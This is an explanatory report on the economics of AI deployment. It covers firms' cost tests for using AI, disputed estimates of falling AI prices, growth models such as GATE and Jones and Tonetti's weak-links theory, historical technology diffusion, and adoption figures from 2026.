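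Binder expects bans to fail because construction would move to places that allow it, and those places would soon be much richer. Rival governments would have a strong motive to permit automated industry, but they would also need ore, electricity, ports, and robots and chips that other countries may refuse to sell. A few large producers could therefore slow growth elsewhere for years. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. A reader who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but offers little evidence about how likely it is. That criticism is fair because the growth rates depend on full automation and a willingness to build, and the model doesn't include a probability for either.

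## When does it pay to deploy AI, and what holds growth back?

Until machines can do all the work, firms will choose between AI and people for each task, largely based on cost. In the deployment formula, V is the work for which AI is the better choice. How much the economy gains from using AI for this work depends on the work that people still have to do.

### The firm's cost test

Running the model is only part of what a firm pays. Somebody usually has to check the output and redo it when it is wrong, and the firm has to connect the AI to its records and change its procedures. Suppose a person does a task for h dollars and AI does it correctly with probability p. Checking catches every mistake, takes a fraction s of the time the task itself takes, and costs the same hourly wage. If a person redoes the failures, the average cost per task is

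c + sh + (1 − p)h + r,

where c is the cost of running the model and r is the cost of reorganising, divided by the number of tasks. This is less than h when

c + r < (p − s)h.

AI can therefore save money only if p is larger than s. If checking takes half as long as the task, a model that succeeds half the time saves no money, even if it is free.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provides a figure for c. It estimates that running a frontier model costs roughly 3% of what a person would, on tasks of the length that the model completes half the time. At an invented wage of $60 an hour, the model would cost $1.80 for a one-hour task. If the firm also spends $30,000 on reorganising and has 10,000 such tasks, the reorganising adds $3 per task.

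| Invented case | Running | Checking | Redoing | Reorganising | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute check | $1.80 | $20 | $30 | $3 | $54.80 | $5.20 |
| 30-minute check | $1.80 | $30 | $30 | $3 | $64.80 | −$4.80 |
| 30-minute check, free model | $0 | $30 | $30 | $3 | $63.00 | −$3.00 |
| 30-minute check, 90% success | $1.80 | $30 | $6 | $3 | $40.80 | $19.20 |
| 20-minute check, only 1,000 tasks | $1.80 | $20 | $30 | $30 | $81.80 | −$21.80 |

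Ten more minutes of checking turn a saving into a loss, even if the model is free. A more reliable model restores the saving. The last row shows why the same system can save money at a large insurer but lose money at a small office.

A firm can also skip the check and accept the mistakes. In the first case, it would then pay $4.80 per task plus the damage from errors in half the tasks, so skipping the check is cheaper if the average mistake costs less than $100. A mistake in a product description might cost that little, but a mistake in a prescription is very unlikely to.

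Redwood Research argues that AI bills are rising because models now do longer tasks, and that running costs have not risen relative to the cost of human labour. It concludes that cost is not an extra bottleneck on top of capability. This seems right for the cost of running the model, which is what the estimate covers. But in the example, the cost of checking alone can make a capable model unprofitable.

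Checking matters even more if the firm lets the AI try again after a failure. Suppose the model has a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of work, so that it completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. If software can check the result at no cost, repeated attempts are cheaper than a person for tasks of up to about five hours, and a tenfold fall in running costs raises that limit to more than eight hours. If a person has to check each attempt, and checking takes a third of the task's time, the limit is about an hour and a half, and the same fall in running costs adds only seven minutes. The true limits are probably shorter, because a model that fails once may well make the same mistake again. Programmers can test much of their work automatically, which helps explain why AI does so much of the coding at AI companies.

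### How fast is AI work getting cheaper?

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper differ. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI) falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates a 13-fold fall a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises that work and gives the example of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

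The price drop in that example is about 80-fold a year, which is typical only for a level of performance that AI has just reached. The price of a given level falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only about fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline in prices than Epoch AI does. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores, and estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). After two years, AI work that once cost a dollar would cost 36 cents at Zhu's rate and less than one cent at Epoch AI's.

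The studies disagree partly because they track different prices. Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI track the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including expensive ones. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because when Zhu tracked only the cheapest of the more capable models, the price still fell by just 37% to 57% a year, depending on the minimum capability required.

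The units also differ. Epoch AI measures the cost of answering a question, which also falls when a model needs fewer tokens or when a small model running for longer replaces a large one. A price per token does not reflect the saving from using fewer tokens. The dates also matter, because half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models appeared, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

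Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline. If a cheap model was trained on the test questions, it can score as well as an expensive one without being as useful. Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale as possibly contaminated. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models but reduced the estimated decline from 40% to 29% a year, and by more under two other statistical treatments. Epoch AI's figure may be exaggerated for a similar reason. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch AI's caveat that developers may tune models to well-known benchmarks.

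A firm needs to know the price per completed task, but the evidence on this price is the weakest. Zhu's data can't show whether it has fallen, because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expects the cost of completed, checked work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because it includes retries and human approval.

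Firms that always use the best model may see their bills rise. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running frontier models is going up 3- to 18-fold a year, as models get larger and reason for longer.

The disagreement about prices matters less to a forecast of V than it seems to. A 13-fold fall in price would cut the running cost in the first row of the table from $1.80 to 14 cents, but the total cost by only 3%. The fall would matter more where AI is expensive to run compared with the wage, as in low-paid work, or where software can do the checking. Elsewhere, V will grow mainly because models become more reliable and easier to check.

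### GATE: a model of the whole loop

Cheaper AI leads to more deployment, which raises output and pays for more AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates this loop for the world economy.

The loop starts with investment in chips and in research on hardware and software. GATE combines the results into "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by software efficiency. At the start, a dollar buys about 10^18 operations a year, based on an H100 chip costing $30,000. In the studies GATE uses for software efficiency, the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. Research raises hardware and software efficiency, but the gains slow as they approach physical limits.

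Effective compute is split between training and inference. The largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the computing left for inference determines how many "digital workers" can do them. Extra inference can partly replace training. In one of the paper's examples, a model that uses 100 times as much computing per task can do work that would otherwise need a training run ten times as large. That work is expensive at first, but becomes about 100 times cheaper once somebody trains the larger model. This could be another reason prices fall fastest when an ability is new.

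Digital workers do the tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. Together with buildings, machines and a fixed factor such as land, they produce the world's output. A planner then divides that output between consumption and new investment to maximise people's welfare over time, and the process repeats.

In the GATE model, adjustment costs slow growth. A small buyer can get twice as many chips for twice the money, but if the whole world tries to expand at once, each extra chip costs more than the last. GATE also includes the rapid ageing of hardware and a limit on the heat that computing may release.

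GATE's users choose its main inputs, including the effective compute needed to automate every task, and the model produces a growth path for each set of assumptions. By default, workers can move freely to tasks AI cannot do, and Epoch AI calls the resulting pace relatively aggressive. It considers the alternative setting, in which nobody can change tasks, extremely conservative. Users can also make investors uncertain about how much compute full automation will take, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment and slow automation.

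The paper describes much of what the model leaves out. In the model, training data never run short, people never invent new tasks, and productivity grows only through AI. The model does not distinguish physical from mental tasks, so enough computing power automates bricklaying as well as bookkeeping, with no delay for robotics. The planner has perfect foresight and invests optimally, unless users turn on uncertainty or an option that makes the planner underinvest in AI research.

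GATE also leaves out the cost of checking AI's work, an omission that matters more to a firm. It measures digital workers by the computing they use and assumes that each is a perfect substitute for a person at the same task, so it can't represent a model that succeeds 50% of the time and needs a human checker. Leaving out productivity growth could make GATE's forecasts too slow, but leaving out robots and checking costs makes them too fast, and this second error is probably larger in the early years.

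### Weak links

GATE treats tasks as complements, meaning more of one does not easily make up for too little of another. The economist William Baumol described a consequence in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's time, but their pay must keep up with wages in industries that have become far more productive. Services whose productivity doesn't improve therefore become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of spending, which slows growth across the economy.

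Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a theory of automation on this idea. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are economists at Stanford, and they call the scarce tasks "weak links". If tasks all matter equally, output is

Y = (average of Y_i^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where Y_i is the amount done of task i, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1, and output is the reciprocal of the average of 1/Y_i.

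Suppose workers do one unit of every task, so output is 1, and AI then makes half of the tasks free and unlimited, so that 1/Y_i falls to zero for those tasks. If workers stay where they are, 1/Y_i is still 1 for the other tasks, the average across all tasks is 0.5, and output doubles. If the idle half of the workers move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get twice as much labour, the average falls to 0.25, and output quadruples.

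More generally, if a share f of tasks becomes free, output is multiplied by (1 − f)^(−σ/(1 − σ)) when workers stay in those tasks and by (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)) when they move to the remaining ones.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
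| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

These figures are upper limits because they leave out the machines and buildings that production also needs. In GATE's production function, where labour tasks account for 65% of income, completing four times as many tasks raises output only about 2.5-fold until investment in other capital catches up.

If workers can move to the tasks AI doesn't do, output is 1/(1 − f) times what it would be if they couldn't, where f is the share of tasks AI does. This holds whatever the elasticity, σ, and means ten times the output when AI does 90% of tasks. Binder's 20-fold increase, with one task in 20 left to people, is what the formula gives when σ is zero and everyone can move, but output would not rise at all if nobody could.

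### How well is the elasticity known?

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They cite a review of many studies in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour averages 0.3, and two recent papers that estimate it at 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates are upper bounds on σ because they also include the effect of firms handing more tasks to machines.

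The history of computers also suggests a low value of σ. Chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other tasks, firms would have shifted so much production to it as it got cheaper that its share would have risen. By the formula above, making all of today's computer work free would raise output by only about 3% if σ is 0.5, and by little more than 1% if σ is 0.3.

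This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but weaker evidence for any particular value. If AI did 90% of tasks and workers could move, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the gain from 27-fold to 100-fold. The estimates also describe an economy in which machines took over tasks gradually. If nearly everything else were free, firms would have much stronger reasons to redesign their products around the scarce tasks, and nobody has observed how far they could take this.

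### From past automation to future growth

Jones and Tonetti use American data to work out how automation has contributed to growth. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper. If machines improve gradually, the two cost the same at that moment, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than people do, by at least three percentage points a year. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

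These results rely on Jones and Tonetti's measure of how many tasks machines took over each year, which they got by prompting ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this a "heroic measurement", and the paper is still marked preliminary.

AI might not follow the same pattern. If a model costs 3% of a worker's wage when it can first do a task, switching to it brings a large gain at once. But checking and redoing its work can use up most of that gain. In the 20-minute example, the firm saves 9% of the wage instead of 97%, which is much closer to the gradual switch that Jones and Tonetti describe. The firm gets the rest of the gain as the model becomes more reliable.

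They simulate two futures. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, American growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. Income can't actually become infinite, so the model must omit some limit, such as land or energy, but the acceleration before that point could be real. The acceleration comes late because growth explodes only once machines take over the last weak links.

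### Where the two sides disagree

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously limit growth. The optimists' models have weak links too. GATE allows only elasticities below 1, and it combines tasks with essentially the same equation as Jones and Tonetti. The two sides differ mainly on whether and how soon AI will take over the last tasks.

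In the table, the share of tasks AI can do matters more than the exact elasticity. With σ at 0.3 and mobile workers, going from 90% to 99% of tasks raises output another 27-fold, while raising σ to 0.5 at 90% raises it less than fourfold. Two forecasters using the same equation will predict very different output if one expects AI to do everything by 2035 and the other expects it to stall at 90%.

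Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones from the optimists' side, largely confirms this. In the fastest of Jones's scenarios that it discusses, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, which would double the economy in under six years. The blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three. The blogger argues that past rates of automation are a poor guide if one technology can learn nearly any task, which earlier machines such as the combine harvester could not do.

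Optimists can also argue that weak links attract investment, because when a task becomes the bottleneck, its wage rises and so does the reward for automating it. In the firm's test, a higher h makes (p − s)h larger as long as p exceeds s, so AI that was too expensive to run or install starts to pay. The argument is strong for tasks that AI can do and software can check. It fails where checking requires the same scarce skill and takes so long that p − s is negative, because a higher wage can't make it positive. If only an experienced surgeon can judge an AI's surgical plan, and judging it takes nearly as long as making one, a shortage of surgeons makes checking more expensive too.

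Economists reply that the remaining tasks may be hard to see until everything around them is automated. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The history of computing supports him, since computers improved enormously for decades without a lasting surge in growth. But AI might learn to choose the matrix, which those computers could not do. Epoch AI finds that no current model meets its standard for an employee, which shows that important tasks remain but not how long they will.

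Growth also depends on which tasks are left to people. In the equation, every task is essential to all output, but heavy industry hardly depends on doctors or lawyers. If only jobs like those are left, measured GDP might grow slowly while the output of steel, robots and electricity doubles every few years. If the remaining tasks were in construction or maintenance, they could slow industrial growth, however small their share of the economy.

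## How long did earlier technologies take to spread, and does their pace apply to AI?

People rarely switch to a better method as soon as it becomes available. In the deployment formula, this delay lowers uptake (a), the share of worthwhile AI work that people permit and adopt. Forecasters usually estimate how fast uptake will rise by looking at earlier technologies, whose use tends to follow an S-shaped path called an adoption curve.

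### The shape of the curve

The most common equation for the curve is the logistic function,

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))).

A(t) is the share of people or firms using the technology at time t. A forecaster has to estimate the other three numbers. The ceiling, K, is the share at which adoption levels off. The speed, k, sets how steep the curve is, and the midpoint, m, is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

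The time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling depends only on the speed. At 10%, e^(−k(t − m)) equals 9, so t is ln 9 / k years before the midpoint. The curve is symmetrical, so adoption reaches 90% the same number of years after the midpoint. The whole climb takes

2 × ln 9 / k ≈ 4.4/k years.

The ceiling is the hardest number to estimate early on. Suppose that 2% of firms use a new kind of AI agent and that k is 0.61. If the ceiling is 20%, then 5.5% of firms will use it after two years. If the ceiling is 80%, the figure is 6.4%. A survey could easily miss that difference. After seven years, the figures are 18% and 52%.

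Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, applies the logistic function to AI adoption and assumes that firms will eventually automate 80% of the tasks AI can do. If AI can do 60% of the economy's tasks, firms would eventually automate 48% of all tasks. Chen chose these values to stress-test the financial system, not as a forecast.

The logistic function also describes how many adopters a technology has better than how heavily they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow the function once the data include intensity of use. Deployment depends on both, so a curve that fits the number of AI users well can still give a poor forecast of how much work AI does.

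### Why adoption starts slowly

The logistic function gives no reason for the S shape. The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed one in 1969, and his model has since fitted many products in many countries, according to *Diffusion of New Products*. As Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn explain in *The Bass Model*, it assumes that a person who has not yet adopted does so at a rate of

p + qF,

where F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product. The coefficient p represents people who decide independently, and q represents people who imitate earlier adopters. Imitation adds little at first because there are few people to imitate.

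*Product Adoption and Diffusion* reports average values of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q. With q at 0.45, adoption is fastest after about 6 years if p is 0.03 and after about 14 years if p is 0.0007. In both cases, adoption takes eight to ten years to climb from 10% to 90%. A low p, which means that few people adopt independently, therefore mostly lengthens the slow start.

*Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion* points out that differences between adopters can produce an S-shaped curve, just as imitation can. If AI becomes steadily more reliable, for example, the few firms that tolerate many errors will adopt it first, followed by the large number with average standards and then the strictest. In that case, uptake depends on how fast AI improves, and the number of earlier adopters is of little help in predicting it.

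Lilien and colleagues also warn of a success bias. Researchers mostly have sales data for products that succeeded, so anyone who bases a forecast on those products is assuming that the new product will succeed too.

### What two centuries of data show

The largest recent collection of adoption curves comes from Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*. They fitted logistic curves to national data and kept 1,750 good fits, covering 112 technologies. The median curve took 27.5 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The median was 44 years for the oldest technology, which dates from 1743, and 7.2 years for the newest, which dates from 2011.

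Small, cheap, standardised technologies that need few materials spread faster than large or complex ones. Technologies that replaced an existing one spread more slowly than those that did something new. AI software is cheap to try and users need no new materials, but firms often have to customise it, and it often replaces an established way of working. Robots need more materials, so they are likely to spread more slowly. But these traits are only a rough guide, because no combination of technology and country characteristics explained more than 32% of the variation in speed.

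Other economists measure the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. This lag doesn't include the time the technology then takes to approach its maximum level of use there. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found an average lag of 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries.

Comin and Hobijn had to infer most adoption dates, using a method described in the 2008 working version of their paper. Use of a technology grows quickly after it arrives and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply probably started recently. From this, they estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, which was 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, and that Japan did so in 1901. The method often fails. For 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, it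 gave an adoption date more than ten years before the invention, and they excluded these from their results.

In the working version, the average lag is 47 years and the median is 35. Both figures weight every country equally, although the United States and the United Kingdom adopted new technologies much sooner than most. Since rich countries do a large share of the world's desk work, the average lag is too long for a forecast of global AI deployment.

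Comin and Hobijn also found that lags are 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later, and that this trend began long before digital technology. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their results.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag in years |
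|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The trend can't continue in a straight line. If the lag had kept falling by 4.3 years per decade from the internet's six years, it would have reached zero for technologies invented in the late 1990s, yet 3G took seven years. The figures for mobile networks also make recent technologies seem to spread faster than they did, because they count people who live within range of a network, whether or not they use it.

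A more basic problem is that the lags for solar power and electric cars include product development. They start from the first silicon solar cell and a General Motors prototype, which were far from competing with coal plants and petrol cars. Much of the lag was therefore time spent making the product good and cheap enough. In the deployment formula, that corresponds to slow growth in V (the volume of work for which AI is the better choice), not slow uptake. A forecaster who adds a 41-year lag to the date when a capable and affordable AI system arrives counts that development time twice.

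### Electric motors and the rebuilding of factories

A technology that is ready for use can still take decades to have its full effect. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. The largest productivity gains took about 40 years to arrive.

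The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, so the work hardly changed. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings. But this often meant building a new factory, and owners whose old factories still ran well had little reason to build one.

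Deployment and productivity can therefore rise at different times. Measured by work done, a factory with one big electric motor had already adopted electricity, but most of the benefit came later. AI that takes over a clerk's tasks one by one may likewise do a lot of work before anyone redesigns the office.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can also hide a new technology's early benefits. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain that firms adopting a major technology spend heavily on new procedures, training and software. Statisticians count the hours this work takes but miss much of the value it creates.

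Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and their firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls 10%, although the ten may have created something worth more than the lost output. If all 100 workers later make 120 units a year, productivity seems to jump without any recorded investment to explain it. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

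Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that firms aren't using AI. They are equally poor evidence of a coming boom, because the figures would also be weak if AI were doing little useful work. Data on how much firms spend on redesigning jobs and retraining staff would help show whether productivity is weak because firms are still investing in these changes or because AI isn't doing much. If firms are spending little, there is no hidden investment to raise productivity later.

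### Does the historical pace apply to AI?

Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion as one of three questions that divide AI forecasters. Those who expect slow diffusion cite David's work and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The part of their case that rests on history has three premises:

1. Earlier technologies of this importance took decades mainly because firms had to reorganise work around them.
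2. Firms also have to reorganise before AI can do much of their work.
3. People will do the reorganising, about as slowly as before.

Those who expect rapid diffusion cite *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Their argument also has three main premises:

1. Software reaches firms over networks and devices they already have.
2. AI able to act as a worker can learn a job as a new employee does, so a firm can use it without changing much.
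3. Where work does have to change, AI can plan the change and carry out most of it.

AI can be delivered over existing networks, which helps explain how ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But this removes only the wait for equipment. Computers spread well before they had much effect on productivity. The microprocessor appeared in 1971, and Inference Magazine dates the productivity gains to the mid-1990s. A firm can give every employee an AI system in an afternoon without changing its forms, approvals or division of labour.

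The case for slow diffusion mostly assumes that people will do the reorganising. Those who expect rapid diffusion assume that AI can learn the job and make the changes itself. An electric motor could not do this, so someone can accept everything David wrote about factories and still expect AI to spread quickly. Past adoption curves cannot settle whether AI has this ability.

Today's systems don't yet meet that condition. They fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and an AI that can't do a job unaided probably can't redesign a department. But AI can speed up its own adoption without doing all the work. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 model by Tom Davidson in which automating part of the world's mental work accelerates later adoption. For example, an agent that can connect two databases removes one delay, even if a manager still has to plan the rest.

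Inference Magazine expects most of the difficulty of installing AI to fade as models become able to work alone for longer. It also expects people to remain liable for what AI does, and many to manage teams of agents. On these assumptions, AI would add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. That would be fast by historical standards but far slower than growth in Binder's automated economy.

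The argument for rapid diffusion is weakest where delays have causes other than a lack of skill. AI could write new procedures for a hospital overnight, but managers would still have to approve them and staff would have to agree to follow them. Competition pushes firms to move faster, but it puts much less pressure on public agencies and monopolies.

### What evidence would settle it?

Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence from current systems can settle the dispute, and suggest that settling it may require observing much more capable AI. This seems too pessimistic, because the two sides already make different predictions about what will happen as models improve.

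The most direct test is how long a firm takes to go from buying an AI system to using it routinely. If AI can do more and more of the reorganising, this time should shrink with each generation of models, even for complicated work at similar firms. If the time stays at a year while the models get much better, people are probably what limits the speed of adoption. Researchers would have to measure the time directly, because users can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial of AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

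Comparing old and new firms would also help. A new firm can organise itself around AI from the start, as the owner of a new factory could with electric motors. If reorganising is the main obstacle, new firms should hand over far more of their work to AI than established competitors do. If AI can fit into existing jobs and then improve them, the gap should be small. Deployment could still be rapid with a large gap, since new firms could take business from old ones, but winning customers would take time.

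Until such evidence is available, a forecaster can use one speed for present systems and a higher one for AI that can reorganise work. Suppose uptake follows a logistic curve and stands at 5% of its ceiling. At Greene and colleagues' median speed of 0.16, it would take 32 years to reach 90%. At 0.61, their figure for the most recent technology, it would take a little over eight. If uptake grew at the slower speed for five years and then at the faster one, once AI could reorganise work, it would reach 90% in about 12 years in total.

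In this example, waiting five years for such AI delays 90% uptake by less than four years, while never getting it delays uptake by more than 20. For a forecast several decades ahead, whether AI becomes able to install itself matters more than exactly when. The higher speed is a guess, because none of the technologies in the historical data could install themselves.

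## What do the adoption figures show so far?

A forecast of uptake has to start from how much people use AI now, but the available figures seem to contradict each other, largely because they measure different things. In surveys from 2026, the share of firms using AI ranges from 18% to 86%. The leading developers' revenue is growing several times faster than the number of users, yet most firms see no effect on their productivity.

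### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau has the most useful series on firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a sample of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. Since November 2025, the survey has asked whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions" in the last two weeks, rather than only in "producing goods or services". About 18% of businesses reported using AI under the new wording at the end of 2025, compared with about 10% in the last results under the old wording, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a jump that comes mostly from the change in wording.

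Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that republishes the Census data, gives the whole series under the new wording. The share of firms using AI was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.5% in mid-July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. Adoption has sped up, rising 2.5 percentage points in the first five months and 4.8 in the next five and a half.

The Bureau then changed the question again, because an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first survey with the new name, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% and "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused these changes. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose slightly, from 27% to 28%, so the dip does not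 show that adoption has stalled. In the next survey, "yes" answers reached 25.0%.

AI use varies widely by industry and firm size. In May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October, the share was about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% among those with fewer than 50. Most firms are small, so counting every firm equally gives a lower figure than weighting firms by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

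Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms actively use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. An October 2026 revision, which covers seven countries, puts the figure at 78%, according to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a Bulgarian article that also advertises a training course. In a Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of small American businesses used AI, up from 56% in 2024. But all of them had been through the bank's programme for entrepreneurs, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), so they are probably not typical. These surveys differ in whom they ask and what they count as use. The Census series is the best choice for estimating growth because the Bureau kept the same question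 for almost a year.

Employees use AI more widely than the Census count of firms suggests. The Federal Reserve reports that the share of American workers using generative AI for work rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, while the share of adults using it outside work rose from 36% to 50%. Gallup, quoted by 24 Chasa, found that 52% of American employees used AI at work in May 2026, up from 21% in 2023. Some employees probably use a chatbot on their own initiative, and the person who fills in their firm's Census form may not know.

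### Why revenue grows faster than the number of users

Most users still use AI for only a small part of their work. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor use the 2024 figures to question the claim that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20% of people had adopted after three years. A computer cost far more, and its owners may have used it for many more hours.

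Only 18% of the firms using AI in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their core operations. Global News' *‘Not a magic wand’* reports that 27% of businesses in a Canadian survey by the consultancy Deloitte had implemented AI at scale, while 50% were still piloting or experimenting with it.

Developers can also study how people use their models. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) classified samples of how people and businesses use Anthropic's model, Claude. On the chat website, the share of conversations in which people handed over a complete task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39% in the eight months to August 2025. When businesses connected their software directly to Claude, 77% of use was automation, compared with about half on the website. But these percentages don't measure how much of a firm's work AI does, because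 a firm could use AI only for automation and still do 99% of its work without it.

Revenue comes closer to measuring the volume of work. Anthropic took in $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue for both leading developers, with a warning that they calculate it differently. The table compares the annualized growth of these measures.

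| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | 1.5 |
| US workers using generative AI for work | 33% (August 2024) | 41% (November 2025) | 1.2 |
| Claude.ai conversations that hand over a whole task | 27% (around the end of 2024) | 39% (August 2025) | 1.7 |
| OpenAI's quarterly revenue | about $3.5 billion (third quarter of 2025) | $10 billion (third quarter of 2026) | nearly 3 |
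| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | about $1.4 billion (third quarter of 2025) | $17 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 12 |

The two companies' combined revenue grew more than fivefold in a year, while the share of American firms using AI rose by about half. Much of the difference probably comes from existing customers giving AI more and longer tasks. A firm counts once in the Census survey whether it spends $20 or $20 million on AI. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Since $100,000 is a small sum for companies of that size, they have plenty of room to spend more.

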